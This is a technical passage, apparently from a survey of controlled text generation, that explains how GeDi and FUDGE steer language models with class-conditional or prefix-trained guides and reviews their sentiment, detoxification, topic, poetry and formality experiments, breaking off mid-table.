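A class-conditional language model can also classify text. In a blog post on GeDi, Krause and colleagues score the sentence "It was amazing, I loved it!" under both labels. The average loss (the negative logarithm of each token's probability) is 2.4 per token under the positive label and 2.9 under the negative one. The sentence has eight tokens, counting punctuation, so the total losses differ by 4, which makes the sentence about 55 (e⁴) times as probable under the positive label. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 55/56, or 98 per cent, that the sentence is positive.

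In general, write c for the wanted label, c̄ for its opposite and x₁…xₜ for the text so far. The *prior* P(c) is the label's probability before any text, and the *posterior* is its probability given the text:

P(c | x₁…xₜ) = P(c) × P(x₁…xₜ | c) / [ P(c) × P(x₁…xₜ | c) + P(c̄) × P(x₁…xₜ | c̄) ]

To guide the base model, the program needs this posterior for the prefix plus each candidate token. It gets them all at once:

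1. The guide runs once with the wanted label in front of the prefix and once with the opposite label. Each run returns a probability for every possible next token.
2. For each label, the program already has the probability of the prefix from earlier steps. It multiplies this by each candidate's new probability.
3. Bayes' rule converts each pair of products into a posterior.
4. The program multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate by a power of that posterior, and renormalises.

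Only the first step runs a neural network, and the rest is arithmetic. GeDi therefore needs two runs to score all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, while an ordinary classifier needs one run for each token. A classifier such as BERT, which reads text in both directions, would also have to reprocess the whole prefix on every run.

The guide and the base model must split text into the same tokens, or their probabilities can't be matched token by token. A guide built on GPT-2 can steer a larger GPT-2, but steering a model with a different vocabulary requires extra machinery.

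### Three candidates for the next word

Suppose the base model is choosing among three words, and the guide was trained on film reviews. The two labels have equal priors and the prefix is equally probable under both, so only the next word affects how the guide compares the labels.

| Candidate | Guide, positive label | Guide, negative label | Posterior | Base probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
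| superb | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.857 | 0.2 | 0.382 |
| dull | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.091 | 0.3 | 0.061 |
| cinematic | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.557 |

The posterior for "superb" is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.005). Multiplying each posterior by its base probability gives 0.171, 0.027 and 0.25, and dividing by their sum, 0.449, gives the last column. The share of "superb" nearly doubles, while "dull" loses four fifths of its share. The share of "cinematic" rises slightly, but only because the share of "dull" falls so much.

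The guide assigns high probabilities to film vocabulary, which would be a problem in a text about anything else. It assigns a fourth word, "kitchen", a probability of 0.0005 under either label. A program that multiplied the base model's probabilities by the positive predictions alone would boost "cinematic" 40 times as much as "kitchen". Bayes' rule cancels whatever the two labels' predictions have in common, so both words have a posterior of 0.5 and the guide favours neither.

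The blog post illustrates this with an opening from a book, in which a character greets two visitors. When the guide continued the passage under its positive label, the dialogue soon turned into a film review that praised the cast and the director. When GPT-2 generated the text and the contrast steered it, the scene continued as a story, with warm remarks about the people of New York. The arithmetic isolates the effect of the contrast, but this comparison doesn't, because it also replaces a small generating model with a large one.

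But the cancellation removes only what is equally common under both labels. If favourable reviews mention a certain actor more often than hostile ones do, the actor's name gets a posterior above 0.5, and the guide will push the name into texts where it is irrelevant.

### Dividing by length

Krause and colleagues do not use the plain posterior because they found that it becomes poorly calibrated as the text gets longer. For example, if the gap of 0.5 per token in the "amazing" sentence continued for 100 tokens, the odds in favour of the positive label would be e⁵⁰ to 1. Every candidate's posterior would then be almost exactly 1, even for "dull", and the guide would have almost no influence on the choice. That certainty may not be justified, because small errors in the guide's predictions add up over 100 tokens just as real evidence does.

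So GeDi raises each text probability to the power α/t before applying Bayes' rule, where t is the number of tokens and α is a scale learned in training:

P(c | x₁…xₜ) = P(c) × P(x₁…xₜ | c)^(α/t) / [ P(c) × P(x₁…xₜ | c)^(α/t) + P(c̄) × P(x₁…xₜ | c̄)^(α/t) ]

This replaces the total evidence with the average evidence per token. With α = 1, the posterior for the "amazing" sentence falls from 98 to 62 per cent, and it would stay at 62 per cent for a text of any length with the same average gap.

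A side effect is that each new token moves the posterior less than the one before. GeDi compensates with a large guidance strength. The weighted rule is

new probability of v ∝ p(v | s) × P(c | s, v)^ω

where s is the prefix and v the candidate. Appendix D.1 of the paper sets ω at 30. On the plain posterior, an exponent of 30 would be overwhelming, since in the example it would multiply the odds of "superb" against "cinematic" by about ten million. After division by length it is much milder. The table applies ω = 30 to the same three words at different positions, again with a neutral prefix and with α left at 1.

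| Position of the word | superb | dull | cinematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 1st token | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 20th token | 0.575 | 0.039 | 0.386 |
| 100th token | 0.269 | 0.218 | 0.514 |

The same ω therefore steers the first word much more strongly than the hundredth. Since α is learned, the actual strength also differs between guides, and an ω of 30 in GeDi cannot be compared with an exponent of 30 in another method.

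### The token filter

After weighting, GeDi removes some candidate tokens. It ranks the tokens by posterior and keeps them from the top down until those kept hold at least a share ρ of the weighted distribution. It also keeps every token whose posterior is above a threshold τ, on the view that tokens the guide scores this highly need no filtering. GeDi then sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the probabilities of those it kept.

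The main settings are ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.8. For detoxification, Krause and colleagues raised τ to 0.97 and added a class bias of 2, which shifts the prior odds between the labels by a factor of about 7.4.

With ρ at 0.2, the filter may discard up to four fifths of the probability that the weighted rule assigns. In the example it would leave only "superb", which has the highest posterior at every position in the table and always holds more than 0.2 of the weighted distribution. Neither of the other words has a posterior near the threshold of 0.8. Even at the 100th token, where the exponent alone leaves "cinematic" as the most probable word, the filter removes it. A real vocabulary contains many tokens with high posteriors and tiny base probabilities, so more than one token usually survives. Still, the filter can contribute much of the steering, and a reimplementation of GeDi that uses only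 the exponent is likely to give weaker control.

Krause and colleagues describe both the weighting and the filtering as heuristics. In the blog post, they write that the exact details are "perhaps less important" because many rules would work once the posteriors are available. Yang and Klein also note that GeDi "relies on several heuristics", though they acknowledge its strong performance.

### Training the guide to write and to classify

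Ordinary training, as in CTRL, teaches a class-conditional language model to predict the next token under the correct label. But a guide has to tell the labels apart, and better prediction doesn't always help with that. Suppose the guide raises the probability of "cinematic" from 0.02 to 0.03 under both labels because film reviews use the word more than it had predicted. The guide now models film reviews better, but the posterior for each label given "cinematic" is still 0.5. A small model can use much of its capacity on improvements like this.

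GeDi therefore mixes two losses:

L = λ × L_gen + (1 − λ) × L_class

L_gen is the usual next-token loss under the correct label. L_class is −ln P(correct label | whole text), computed with the length-normalised posterior, so it also trains the scale α. At λ = 1, training uses only L_gen, as in CTRL. Lowering λ puts more weight on L_class, which trains the guide to tell the labels apart. Krause and colleagues report that using both losses makes the guide a significantly stronger classifier than using L_gen alone, which makes steering more effective.

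Setting λ to zero would train the guide only on classification, which could leave it unable to guide individual word choices. L_class depends only on the posterior for a complete training text, not on where in the text the evidence appears. In principle, a guide could classify perfectly while predicting the same words under both labels until the last token, but it would be useless for choosing any earlier word. L_gen prevents this by training the predictions at every position on real text with that label.

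Besides making the two-pass trick possible, the generative part of the mixture should help a guide that has few labelled texts to learn from, judging by studies of other classifiers. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) recounts how Ng and Jordan compared naive Bayes, which models the text of each class, with logistic regression, which models only the boundary between classes. Naive Bayes learned faster from few examples, but logistic regression made fewer errors given enough data. A later study of neural networks also found generative classifiers more accurate when labelled data were scarce.

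### What the posterior is a probability of

GeDi's posterior is not the base model's success probability, which the exact rule requires, and the difference remains even if training succeeds completely.

Suppose a positive or negative label is drawn at random according to the priors, and the guide then writes an entire text under that label. Without length normalisation, the posterior is exactly the probability that a text with this opening was written under the positive label. It is a kind of forecast, because the label is fixed from the start and applies to the whole text. If the guide has learned its labelled data perfectly, the posterior for "The film was hardly" is the share of reviews with that opening that are positive.

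So the posterior is exact for the guide's own mixture of two models, but not necessarily for the base model. In the three-word example, the prefix has a posterior of 0.5. Averaging the posteriors one token later, weighted by the mixture's probabilities over its full vocabulary, gives 0.5 again, as it must for a true conditional probability. Weighting by the base model's probabilities gives 0.449. A guide is *consistent* if its score for a prefix equals the average of its scores one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. GeDi's guide is generally not consistent, because this equality holds for its own mixture's probabilities and usually fails for the base model's.

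Length normalisation breaks even the first of these identities, because the exponent α/t changes at every step. The resulting score still lies between 0 and 1, but it only ranks candidates by average evidence.

*Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on applying pretrained language models, points out that a class-conditional guide doesn't have to learn from outside data. One possible fix for this problem is therefore to train the guide on the base model's own outputs, labelled by whether they have the attribute. If such a guide were perfect and its priors matched the base model's rates, the mixture would be the base model. The plain posterior would then be the true success probability, and GeDi would follow the exact rule with ω = 1 and no filter.

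In that ideal case, however, the contrast is unnecessary. A perfect model of the base model's positive texts is already the target distribution, so one could sample from it directly, without the negative label or the base model. The contrast helps only because the guide is smaller than the model it steers and generates worse text. Only the ratio between the guide's two predictions has to be accurate, and an error common to both cancels out.

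This may be an inefficient way to learn a ratio. The thesis gives the example of an attribute that holds whenever a text's first word is "The". A classifier only has to check that word, while a class-conditional language model also has to learn what follows it in every text, which is irrelevant to the attribute. The thesis chooses a classifier for this reason, but describes the argument as intuition rather than an experimental finding. Meng and colleagues similarly argue that guides trained on outside data fit the base model badly and so lower the quality of the text. Their formality experiment tests this against FUDGE, so it is at best indirect evidence about GeDi.

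### Film reviews to books

Cancelling the domain words would be of little use if the guide could distinguish positive from negative only in text about films. To test this, Krause and colleagues trained a guide on IMDb film reviews and used it to steer GPT-2 as it continued openings taken from books. Human raters judged the steered texts to be as book-like as GPT-2's unsteered ones, and the guide gave strong control over sentiment compared with the baselines.

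The human ratings matter here because the automatic evaluation relied on one classifier, fine-tuned on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Lorandi and Belz (2026) point this out in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* and warn that another classifier may give quite different results on the same texts. The treebank also consists of sentences from film reviews, so the classifier used to score book sentiment came from the same domain as the guide. If both misclassified book prose in the same way, the automatic evaluation would not reveal the error.

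The blog post also applies the film-review guide to three openings, one each about a Saudi Arabian air passenger, a Muslim woman and black communities. Without steering, GPT-2 continued all three with suspicion or violence, and with steering it wrote something friendly. These samples were selected, so they show that the effect can occur but not how often it does. Another sample, about a machine-learning paper, includes a quotation in which the computer scientist Andrew Ng praises the work. Krause and colleagues offer it as a sign that steering preserves GPT-2's knowledge of people and subjects. Ng is the right person for the field, but GPT-2 invented the quotation, and a guide for positivity does not penalize pleasant falsehoods.

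### Detoxification

Krause and colleagues trained the toxicity guide on the Jigsaw collection of online comments, which human readers had labelled as toxic or not. They then chose 100 prompts that GPT-2 tends to continue with toxic text. Annotators rated each resulting continuation for toxicity from 1 (not toxic) to 3 (clearly toxic) and for linguistic quality from 1 to 4.

| Model | Toxicity, 1 to 3 | Linguistic quality, 1 to 4 |
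|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.45 | 3.23 |
| GPT-2 with GeDi | 1.17 | 3.44 |

The toxicity scale starts at 1, so the fall from 1.45 to 1.17 removes about three fifths of the measured toxicity. Quality rose slightly, but the rise is only borderline significant (p = 0.05) and too weak to conclude that GeDi improves the writing.

This is better evidence than PPLM's result on nonsensical triggers, because GeDi's prompts were readable English. For example, GPT-2 continued "Do I look like I give a" with a swear word, while the steered model continued it with "good impression" and a paragraph about being in the public eye. But the prompts were chosen because they were provocative, so the scores don't measure how often toxicity occurs in everyday use.

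Krause and colleagues published a revised version in the *Findings* of the EMNLP conference in November 2021. The method is the same, but they also used it to detoxify GPT-3. They softened their general claim from stronger control than the state of the art in the 2020 abstract to control "on par with or better than" earlier methods in the published one.

### Topics, including new ones

Positive sentiment has an obvious opposite, but the opposite of a topic such as "sports" is less clear. Krause and colleagues therefore turn each topic into a yes-or-no question. The wanted label is the word "true" followed by the topic's name, and the opposite label is "false" followed by the same name. The guide learns whether a text matches the named topic, and it needs only two runs per token, however many topics there are. With one label per topic, it would need a run for every topic at each step.

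A GeDi guide was trained on news stories in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Human raters found that it controlled the topic well and that the generated text was still high quality.

Because the topic's name is an ordinary word in the label, a user can steer toward a new topic just by naming it, whereas PPLM needs a list of words. Krause and colleagues call this *zero-shot* topic control. With the label "climate" and the opening "In a shocking finding", GPT-2 wrote about the acidification of the oceans, although the guide had been trained with only the four news categories as labels.

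Krause and colleagues attribute this ability to the guide's pretraining. The guide starts as a pretrained GPT-2, which already represents "climate" as related to oceans and carbon dioxide, and training on the four categories mainly teaches it what "true" and "false" mean in front of a topic. If so, the guide should work well for common words with a clear subject and less well for names that the small GPT-2 represents poorly. The climate sample also cites a study in a scientific journal and a lead author's doctoral thesis, as confidently as a news report would. The guide favors text that resembles writing on the topic, which can include such citations, but it was never trained to check whether a study exists.

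### Seconds per token

GeDi's clearest advantage over PPLM is speed. Krause and colleagues timed both with the same base model, the GPT-2 of 1.5 billion parameters.

| Method | Seconds per token | Time for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.060 | 6 seconds |
| GeDi | 0.095 | 9.5 seconds |
| PPLM | 3.116 | 5 minutes 12 seconds |

GeDi adds 58 per cent to the base model's time. That is close to what the sizes suggest, since two runs of a 345-million-parameter guide involve about 46 per cent as many parameters as one run of the base model. PPLM takes 52 times as long as the base model and 33 times as long as GeDi. (The blog post gives a lower figure for PPLM, nearly 2,000 per cent of extra computation, where these timings imply about 5,100.)

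GeDi should add proportionally less computation as base models grow, provided a guide of the same size remains good enough. Training the guide takes only several hours on a single graphics processor.

A guide that takes little compute may still not transfer well to a newer base model or a subtler attribute. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) tested GeDi on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, asking it to write polite, neutral or impolite text. GPT-4o judged that GeDi produced the requested class 22 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for a plain prompt and 69 per cent for DExperts, a related method that contrasts two separately trained models. GeDi's text had a perplexity of 52, compared with 19 for prompting. An and colleagues were testing GeDi as a rival to their own method, and a different exponent or filter might have improved its results.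 But the task also includes a neutral class, which has no natural opposite label for GeDi to subtract.

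## FUDGE: predicting whether the finished text will have the attribute

GeDi gets its scores indirectly, by comparing two models that predict text. FUDGE, short for "Future Discriminators for Generation", trains a classifier to directly estimate the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, given only its beginning. This is the quantity in the exact rule. Yang and Klein see this prediction about the finished text as the difference between FUDGE and earlier weighted decoding, which scored whether the text so far had the attribute.

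### One label for every prefix

FUDGE's guide learns from reviews cut off at every possible point, whereas an ordinary sentiment classifier learns from complete reviews. Each fragment keeps the label of the full review. In the notes to their code, Yang and Klein give the example of the positive review "This movie is great!", which yields the training pairs ("This", positive), ("This movie", positive), ("This movie is", positive) and so on.

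Labelling the word "This" as positive looks like a mistake, but many negative reviews also begin with "This", so the guide sees the word with both labels. Suppose that ten training texts begin "The film was hardly" and that three of them are positive. If the guide gives this prefix a score of q, its total loss on the ten examples is

−3 ln q − 7 ln(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = 0.3, the share of texts with this opening that turn out to be positive. The same holds for every other prefix. A standard classifier with a standard loss therefore learns to forecast, simply because its examples are unfinished. Most long prefixes occur only once in the training data, so in practice the network has to generalise from similar ones. A review of 20 tokens also provides 20 examples but only one independent judgement of sentiment.

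FUDGE can't simply reuse an existing classifier for complete texts, because predicting a text's eventual class is a very different task from classifying the text as it stands. Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) trained a new guide on prefixes for this reason in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*.

### From 200 candidates to one token

At each step, FUDGE does the following:

1. The base model computes its next-token distribution, and the program keeps the 200 most probable tokens.
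2. The program appends each of these tokens to the prefix, and the guide scores the 200 resulting texts.
3. The program adds the logarithm of each score to the base model's log-probability for that token.
4. A softmax turns the sums into probabilities that add up to one.
5. The program picks a token. In the poetry and topic experiments it drew from the ten most probable, and in the translation experiment it took the most probable one.

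Yang and Klein illustrate the step with a formality guide and candidates such as "want" and "prefer". If the guide estimates the probability of a formal sentence as 0.2 after "want" and 0.8 after "prefer", the program adds −1.61 to the log-probability of "want" and −0.22 to that of "prefer". This multiplies the odds of "prefer" against "want" by four.

GeDi scores the entire vocabulary with two runs of a language model, whereas FUDGE has to evaluate its guide 200 times. This is practical because the guide is tiny. The original experiments used an LSTM, a network that reads text token by token and keeps a running summary, with three layers of 300 units. Generating 420 texts of 80 tokens took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, or about 0.03 seconds per token, compared with a few hours for PPLM.

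Keeping only 200 candidates seems to weaken topic control only slightly. Yang and Klein measured topic control by counting related words that were not among the guide's target words. The average was 0.54 per text with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400.

FUDGE needs the base model's output probabilities but not its activations or gradients. When Yang and Klein wrote, the public interface to GPT-3 offered no gradients, which ruled out PPLM. One can also replace the base model with any other that splits text into the same tokens. However, the guide would still be predicting how the old model would have continued the text, and a better model may produce the attribute from different prefixes. Because FUDGE needs the full output distribution, Jin and colleagues could use it with the open model Qwen2.5 but not with GPT-4.

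### Preparing for a word that comes later

PPLM's word list rewards a listed word at the next position. FUDGE's guide for topics estimates how likely a listed word is to occur anywhere in the rest of the text, so it can also favour words that lead up to a listed one. In Yang and Klein's example from the space topic, the text describes "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". The word "ship" is not on the list for space, but it makes "Earth", which is on the list, more likely to appear later.

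The difference is clearer in poetry. In one couplet, the second line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable, and FUDGE wrote "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." The line has seven syllables through "That's", so writing "clear" next would have made sense and rhymed, but on the eighth syllable. "Pretty" doesn't rhyme with "fear", but its two syllables move "clear" to the tenth. A guide that scores only the text so far would have no basis for favoring "pretty".

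These are single samples, and the base model might have written "pretty clear" without any guidance. They illustrate what a forecast can do, and the experiments below test whether it does so often enough to matter.

### Adding several guides together

A user may want a text with two attributes, a₁ and a₂. The exact rule then needs the probability of having both. If the two are independent given the prefix s, this is a product:

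p(a₁ and a₂ | s) = p(a₁ | s) × p(a₂ | s)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the program can add the log-probabilities from separately trained guides, one per attribute, to the base model's. This requires no texts that have both attributes and no new guide for each combination.

The condition is that, once the prefix is known, learning that the finished text has one attribute does not change the probability that it has the other. This often fails. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the words "planet" and "orbit" always occur together. Each has a 20 per cent chance of occurring later after one candidate token and a 10 per cent chance after another. The first candidate is then twice as likely to lead to both words, but adding the logarithms treats it as four times as likely (0.04 against 0.01), because it counts the same evidence twice. Adding guides for overlapping attributes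 therefore has the same effect as raising the guidance strength. When two attributes tend to exclude each other, the sum can favour a token after which each attribute is likely but both together are almost impossible.

Topic control needs one more step, because a text about space doesn't have to contain every word on the list. Yang and Klein assume that λ words are enough. They imagine drawing λ words at random from a list of N and requiring all of them to occur. Each word then has a λ/N chance of being among those drawn, so the average amount to add to a token's log-probability is

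(λ/N) × [ log p(w₁ | s, v) + … + log p(w_N | s, v) ]

where v is the candidate token and p(w | s, v) is the chance that the word w occurs later. With λ = 4 and the 18-word list for space, every word's log-probability gets a weight of 0.22.

This is a reasonable heuristic, but it isn't the probability that four listed words will occur. Calculating that probability would require averaging the probabilities of the possible draws, but the formula averages their logarithms. In effect λ is a guidance strength, and Yang and Klein describe it as controlling the strength of conditioning. They chose 4 after trying values from 1 to 6 on a separate list of fantasy words. They adjusted the strength only in the topic experiment, not in the other two.

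In a further departure, the guide predicts whether a word will occur from the current position onwards, even if it has already occurred. Yang and Klein did this to keep the text on topic after the first relevant word. But it means the attribute changes at every step, so the factors from successive steps no longer cancel and the finished texts do not follow a target distribution for any single attribute.

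Later researchers have combined more guides. *Grammar Control in Dialogue Response Generation for Language Learning Chatbots* (2025) applies FUDGE to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a separate guide for each grammar skill a learner might practise. According to *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), which builds on that work, the tests required up to six of 29 skills in a single reply.

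### Finishing Shakespeare's couplets

The poetry experiment is the cleanest test of the method, because a program can check the result. Yang and Klein took the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 write the second. The new line had to be in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, every second one stressed), rhyme with the first line, and end a sentence. A rule-based checker looked up stresses and rhymes in a pronouncing dictionary.

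FUDGE used separate guides for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence. The rhyme and sentence guides also received the number of syllables left, and the rhyme guide received the required sound. All three were trained on text generated by GPT-2. This text contained practically no correct couplets, but separate guides could still learn from it because ordinary prose contains many iambic stretches, words with a given sound and sentence endings. The independence assumption is only roughly true here, since the rhyme and the end of the sentence both depend on the last word.

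| Method | Correct couplets | Grammaticality, 0 to 1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned model | 21% | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0% | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 44% | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 45% | 0.29 | 333.8 |

FUDGE succeeded about twice as often as the fine-tuned model, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). But its output was less fluent. Grammaticality, as estimated by a separate classifier, fell from 0.52 to 0.44, and perplexity rose by 60 per cent. Some increase in perplexity is unavoidable because the base model never met the requirement in 154 attempts, so correct lines must come from its less probable output.

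Shakespeare's own score, which Yang and Klein say they include as a joke, shows the limits of the checker. A fifth of his lines contain words missing from the dictionary, and others use loose rhymes or drop a syllable to fit the metre.

FUDGE's failures are mostly wrong rhymes or syllable counts, along with surplus punctuation, as in "and for the joy of thee, and for love's,.... I,.". Some tasks were impossible. For example, one of Shakespeare's lines ends in "prognosticate", which the dictionary does not list, so no answer could count as a rhyme. Yang and Klein acknowledge that a system like Hafez, a poetry generator that enforces metre and rhyme as hard rules, could in principle have succeeded every time. But such rules work only where a program can tell at each word whether the constraint is already broken, which it can't do for topic or formality.

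PPLM's complete failure surprised Yang and Klein. They found that its predictors for metre and rhyme were very poor, and suggest that the base model's last hidden layer does not contain the relevant information in a form that is easy to extract. PPLM's predictors receive the text only through this layer, whereas FUDGE's guides read the text itself. The explanation is plausible, since GPT-2 was trained to predict words, not sounds. It also makes the result weak evidence about the value of looking ahead. For this test, PPLM's predictors were also given the required rhyme and the number of syllables left, so they had the information needed to plan but seem to have lacked information about how words sound.

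### Staying on a topic

The topic experiment used PPLM's word lists and openings, with three 80-token texts for each combination. Because counting the listed words would have rewarded a program for reciting them, Yang and Klein built a second, hidden list from the original words' nearest neighbours in a standard table of word similarities. They then counted how many different words from the hidden list occurred in each text. Three raters also compared each FUDGE text with its counterpart from each rival method.

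| Method | Hidden words per text | Perplexity | On topic, by raters | Fluency, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.22 | 37.1 | 16% | 4.11 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.28 | 24.9 | 24% | 3.95 |
| Weighted decoding | 0.14 | 33.8 | 49% | 2.50 |
| PPLM, no reranking | 0.48 | 43.1 | 45% | 4.05 |
| FUDGE | 0.59 | 40.7 | 74–78% | 4.16–4.30 |

FUDGE has a range in the last two columns because raters judged it again in each comparison. The first column gives the average number of hidden words per text, not a success rate, and even FUDGE averaged less than one. Its lead over PPLM on this measure is fairly small and only just significant (p = 0.04). Raters saw a much larger difference, judging 74 per cent of FUDGE's texts to be on topic against 45 per cent of PPLM's. They also rated FUDGE's texts slightly more fluent.

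The comparison with weighted decoding is the most informative about looking ahead. Both methods leave the base model's activations alone and change only the next-token probabilities. But weighted decoding adds a fixed bonus of 4 to the logit of every listed word, while FUDGE also raises the probability of words that make a listed word likely later. The fixed bonus often led to loops, including one that repeated the word "imports" until the end of the text. Yang and Klein had tuned the bonus on the fantasy list, where only 4 gave reasonable success without a collapse in variety, but variety still collapsed on the seven test lists.

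The perplexity scores in the table do not reveal this failure, since the looping texts have a lower perplexity than the base model's. When Yang and Klein measured perplexity again with another language model, Transformer-XL, the average for weighted decoding was about 7,800, against 34 for the base model. The choice of scoring model also affects closer comparisons. FUDGE has a lower perplexity than PPLM in the table, but a slightly higher one under Transformer-XL (42.8 against 38.7).

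The result also depends on the strength λ. At λ = 2, FUDGE's average falls to 0.49 hidden words, practically the same as PPLM's, and its perplexity is 38.6. At λ = 8, the average rises to 0.76, but perplexity reaches 56.5 and grammaticality drops from 0.79 to 0.74. Yang and Klein evaluated texts that PPLM's developers had already published, so the experiment compares one setting of PPLM with several of FUDGE. PPLM might have scored higher with a larger step size, though its text would probably have been less fluent.

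Yang and Klein suspect that fine-tuning did badly here because the training text made the model more repetitive. They trained it on the original model's output to keep the two models similar, and generated text is more repetitive than human writing. FUDGE's guide was trained on the same kind of text, but it doesn't generate text, so it could not pass on the repetition in this way.

### More formal translations

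The task in the third experiment was to translate informal Spanish telephone conversations into formal English while preserving the speaker's meaning. Yang and Klein measured the translations with *BLEU*, which scores overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100. The references were English versions that editors had cleaned up and made more fluent, and none of the methods were trained on them. A separate classifier estimated the probability that each output was formal.

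The guide's input was only the English text, not the Spanish. It learned from formality-labeled sentences about entertainment and music, while the evaluating classifier learned from sentences about family and relationships in the same collection. Yang and Klein ran the test with the translation model as released, and again after fine-tuning it on the conversations with their original, informal translations.

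| Method | BLEU, as released | Formality, as released | BLEU, fine-tuned | Formality, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model alone | 16.98 | 0.45 | 22.03 | 0.41 |
| FUDGE | 17.96 | 0.51 | 22.18 | 0.48 |
| Translation, then rewriting | 7.87 | 0.96 | 9.63 | 0.97 |

FUDGE made both versions of the model somewhat more formal without harming the translation. With the released model, BLEU rose by about one point, presumably because the guide made some of the false starts and fillers that the model had copied from speech less likely. The alternative in the last row passes each translation to a second model that rewrites it formally. The rewritten text was almost perfectly formal, but the BLEU score fell by more than half because the text was often no longer a translation of the source. FUDGE avoids this because the translation model still proposes every word.

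The improvement is modest, though. Many changes only correct capitals and punctuation, such as capitalizing the first word of "that was what you had to do". Others go a little further, turning "Ah, in my, in England, for example" into "Ah, in England, for example". The average formality of the outputs is still only 0.51, on the border between formal and informal.

PPLM was awkward to apply because its classifier takes the translation model's internal states as input, and these depend on a Spanish source sentence, which the formality data doesn't have. Yang and Klein therefore translated the data's English sentences into Spanish first. With the fine-tuned model, PPLM had a BLEU score of 21.94 and a formality score of 0.40, so it made the translations no more formal.

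### When the method is exact

Suppose the guide's score for every prefix equals the probability that the base model's finished text will have the attribute. Suppose also that the program scores the whole vocabulary, leaves the strength at 1 and samples from the full resulting distribution. FUDGE then follows the exact rule at every step, so its texts follow the target distribution.

Training can in principle produce such a guide. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, show that FUDGE's loss is smallest when the guide's score equals the true success probability, provided that the base model wrote the continuations in the training data. The prefixes can come from anywhere, because more examples of one prefix make the guide more accurate there without changing the probability it should learn. That probability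 is an average over the base model's continuations, so training on another writer's continuations can give a different value. Suppose human reviewers who write "The film was hardly" go on to praise the film three times in ten, while the base model would do so six times in ten. A guide trained on the human reviews learns 0.3, but the exact rule requires 0.6.

Since only the ratios between the candidates' scores matter, FUDGE can also use a rhyme guide whose outputs aren't proper probabilities.

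None of the three experiments meets all the conditions. The poetry guides were trained on text from the base model, but they were imperfect, the program added their outputs as if they were independent, and it sampled from only ten tokens at each step. The formality guide was trained on sentences written by people, and the program decoded greedily. The topic guides predicted an attribute that changed during generation.

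Pruning to 200 candidates would break the guarantee even with a perfect guide. If only "clear" can complete a line correctly and the base model ranks it 300th, the program discards it before the guide scores it, and every remaining choice fails. An imperfect guide can also cause failure by giving a high score to a token that cannot lead to a text with the attribute. Yang and Klein give both reasons for saying that FUDGE "cannot fully guarantee that all outputs possess the desired attribute". Failures can be common when the attribute is rare, as with the couplets, 56 per cent of which failed the checker.

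### Looser versions of the rule

Later users have kept the training on prefixes but changed how the scores enter the distribution. Jin and colleagues used FUDGE to make a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters speak Japanese simple enough for beginners. They combined the two models' logits as

λ × (guide's logit) + (1 − λ) × (base model's logit)

with λ = 0.8 in their main test. Under Bayes' rule both terms would have a weight of 1. Here the base model's weight is only 0.2, so a token it considers 1,000 times as likely as another comes out only four times as likely before the guide has any say. What probably saves the text is that the program considers only the base model's 50 favourite tokens, and Jin and colleagues suspect as much. Above λ = 0.9, they found that fluency fell off sharply.

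In a test with six students of Japanese, FUDGE made the chatbot much easier to understand. Each student held a six-turn spoken conversation with each version. They understood 83.3 per cent of its replies with FUDGE, against 39.4 per cent with a simple prompt. A detailed prompt and a program that picked the easiest of five drafts each reached 58.3 per cent. The prompted versions also tended to drift back towards difficult language as the conversation went on, while FUDGE stayed at about the same level, as expected of a method that acts on every token. The gap is large, but six students are too few to make the exact percentages reliable.

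Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, combined two such guides to make news headlines more attractive. One rewards chosen devices, such as a question or a hint of mystery, and the other penalises clickbait. Both were trained on headline prefixes, with less weight on very short ones. The weighting doesn't bias the predictions, because all copies of a prefix have the same length and so the same weight.

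The program subtracts the clickbait probability from a token's log-probability, whereas Bayes' rule would add the logarithm of the probability of avoiding clickbait. The resulting penalty is gentle. If one candidate has a clickbait probability of 0.99 and another has 0.5, Bayes' rule cuts the odds of the first relative to the second by a factor of 50. The formula used by Aperstein and colleagues, with their penalty weight of 1, cuts them by a factor of 1.6. Their evidence for the rewriting is five example headlines, without human ratings, and the results are mixed. In one example, about a Pentagon contract for Lockheed Martin, the version meant to be restrained ends with "But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", an insinuation that was not in the original headline.

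## What data each guide learns from, and when labels are needed

All the guides except PPLM's word lists learned from labelled text, but the text and labels came from different sources. For Yang and Klein's poetry guides, GPT-2 generated the text and a program labelled it, while people wrote and labelled the sentences for their formality guide. NADO, Meng and colleagues' method for estimating success probabilities with a small network, always learns from text generated by the base model.

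| Guide | Text it learns from | Source of the labels | Size of the guide | If the base model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM, word list | None | None; a person writes the list | No trained parameters | Nothing to retrain |
| PPLM, classifier | Film-review sentences (SST-5), online comments (Jigsaw) | People | About 1,000 parameters per class | Retrain the classifier |
| GeDi | Film reviews (IMDb), online comments (Jigsaw), news stories (AG News) | Labels supplied with each collection | 345 million parameters | Nothing, if the tokens match |
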